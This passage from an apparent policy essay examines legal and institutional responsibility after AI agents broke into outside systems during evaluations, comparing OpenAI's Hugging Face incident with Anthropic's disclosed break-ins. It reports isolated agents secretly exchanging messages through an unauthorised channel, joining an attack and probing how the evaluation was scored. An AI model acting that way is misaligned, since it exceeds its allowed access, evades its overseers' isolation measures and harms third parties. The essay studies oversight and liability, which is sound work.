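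METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, published a review of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers.

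METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models and computing power. It was therefore less dependent on OpenAI than a hired auditor would be, but it could not impose penalties or compel anyone to give evidence. Its review gave other forums something to question OpenAI about, but did not replace them.

In Anthropic's case, the company itself disclosed its models' three break-ins on 30 July. They happened during evaluations dating back to April. Reuters reported a fourth incident on 9 September. The table compares the Hugging Face attack with Anthropic's first three incidents.

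| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Injured party | Hugging Face | Three organisations |
| When it happened | 11–13 July | From April |
| Who disclosed it first | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Anthropic, on 30 July |
| What the developer accepted | That its agents had probably carried out the attack | That its models had broken in and the tests were misconfigured |
| Who took it up | METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, California's attorney general, and Senator Josh Hawley | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as part of a wider inquiry |

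The FTC's inquiry also covers OpenAI and other developers. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It therefore should not be treated simply as a response to the attack, though the FTC can now ask about the attack.

Both companies accepted that their models had caused the damage, which is not the same as accepting liability. Ball's proposal would not have protected either company from a claim for compensation, because it excludes harm from a developer's own use of its model. He gives the example of a model that escapes from a test and defrauds people on the internet.

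That boundary is less clear when a contractor runs the test. Meta and Google disclosed intrusions that occurred during tests involving Irregular, a private security company that AI developers hire to test their models. If a contractor left a test connected to the internet, the developer might argue that the contractor was a user who had misused the model. The contractor might reply that it was only doing the developer's work. A law based on Ball's proposal would have to specify whether such a contractor counts as a user. Otherwise, the victim could lose its claim against the party with the most money.

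State testers can face the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute has also run models on the live internet, where a mistake can affect people who never agreed to take part. Parliament can question the institute's officials, but a foreign victim has no vote in Britain and might have to ask its own government to complain. An incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, led to an Australian inquiry. A local inquiry can establish what happened to the portal and whether officials protected it well, but it has less power over companies and witnesses in other countries.

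### Mixed organisations or ordinary contracts?

OpenAI and Anthropic, hybrids that mix business with a mission, had intrusions during tests, and so did Meta and Google, which are ordinary companies. The simplest explanation for all four is that somebody tested a model's hacking ability without properly cutting it off from other people's computers. A listed company with no charity or trust above it can make that mistake just as easily as a hybrid.

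Much of the confusion about responsibility can also arise without any mixing of sectors. A developer and a contractor can each assume that the other has checked the connection, which is an example of the problem of many hands.

Incidents can also be reported late simply because the developer doesn't know about them. Illinois will require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours of learning about them. If a contractor notices an intrusion and doesn't tell the developer, the 72 hours may not start. A deadline like this would have helped with Anthropic's earliest breaches only if someone had recognised them in April.

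Some questions about responsibility do depend on the combination of a charity and a company. Anyone investigating the June warning at OpenAI has to ask what the managers and the company's board knew, and also what the charity's safety committee knew and whether it could have stopped a test of an unreleased model. This uncertainty comes from how OpenAI divided authority between the charity and the company, so a better contract with a tester wouldn't remove it.

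Assessors depend partly on the developers whose models they test. A nonprofit such as METR can avoid financial pressure by refusing fees, but it still needs access to the models, while a company such as Irregular needs both access and customers. Anthropic's halt to external cybersecurity evaluations after its breaches was a sensible precaution, but it also showed that a developer can suspend outside testing whenever it chooses.

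Assigning duties according to who controls each part of a test could close most of these gaps. Whoever runs the computers should have to isolate them and be able to stop the test at once. The developer should have to tell the tester how the model has misbehaved before, and each should have to inform the other of an intrusion within hours. One of them should also have to notify the victim, so that it doesn't have to discover the attack itself, as Hugging Face did.

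A law could let the victim claim full compensation from either the developer or the tester, who would then settle their shares between themselves. A hospital could then recover its losses without first finding out who had left the connection open. The rule might deter nonprofit testers, since one large claim could bankrupt them. The law could therefore make the developer cover the nonprofit's share unless the nonprofit had been grossly negligent, much as the US Department of Energy covers the contractors who run its nuclear laboratories.
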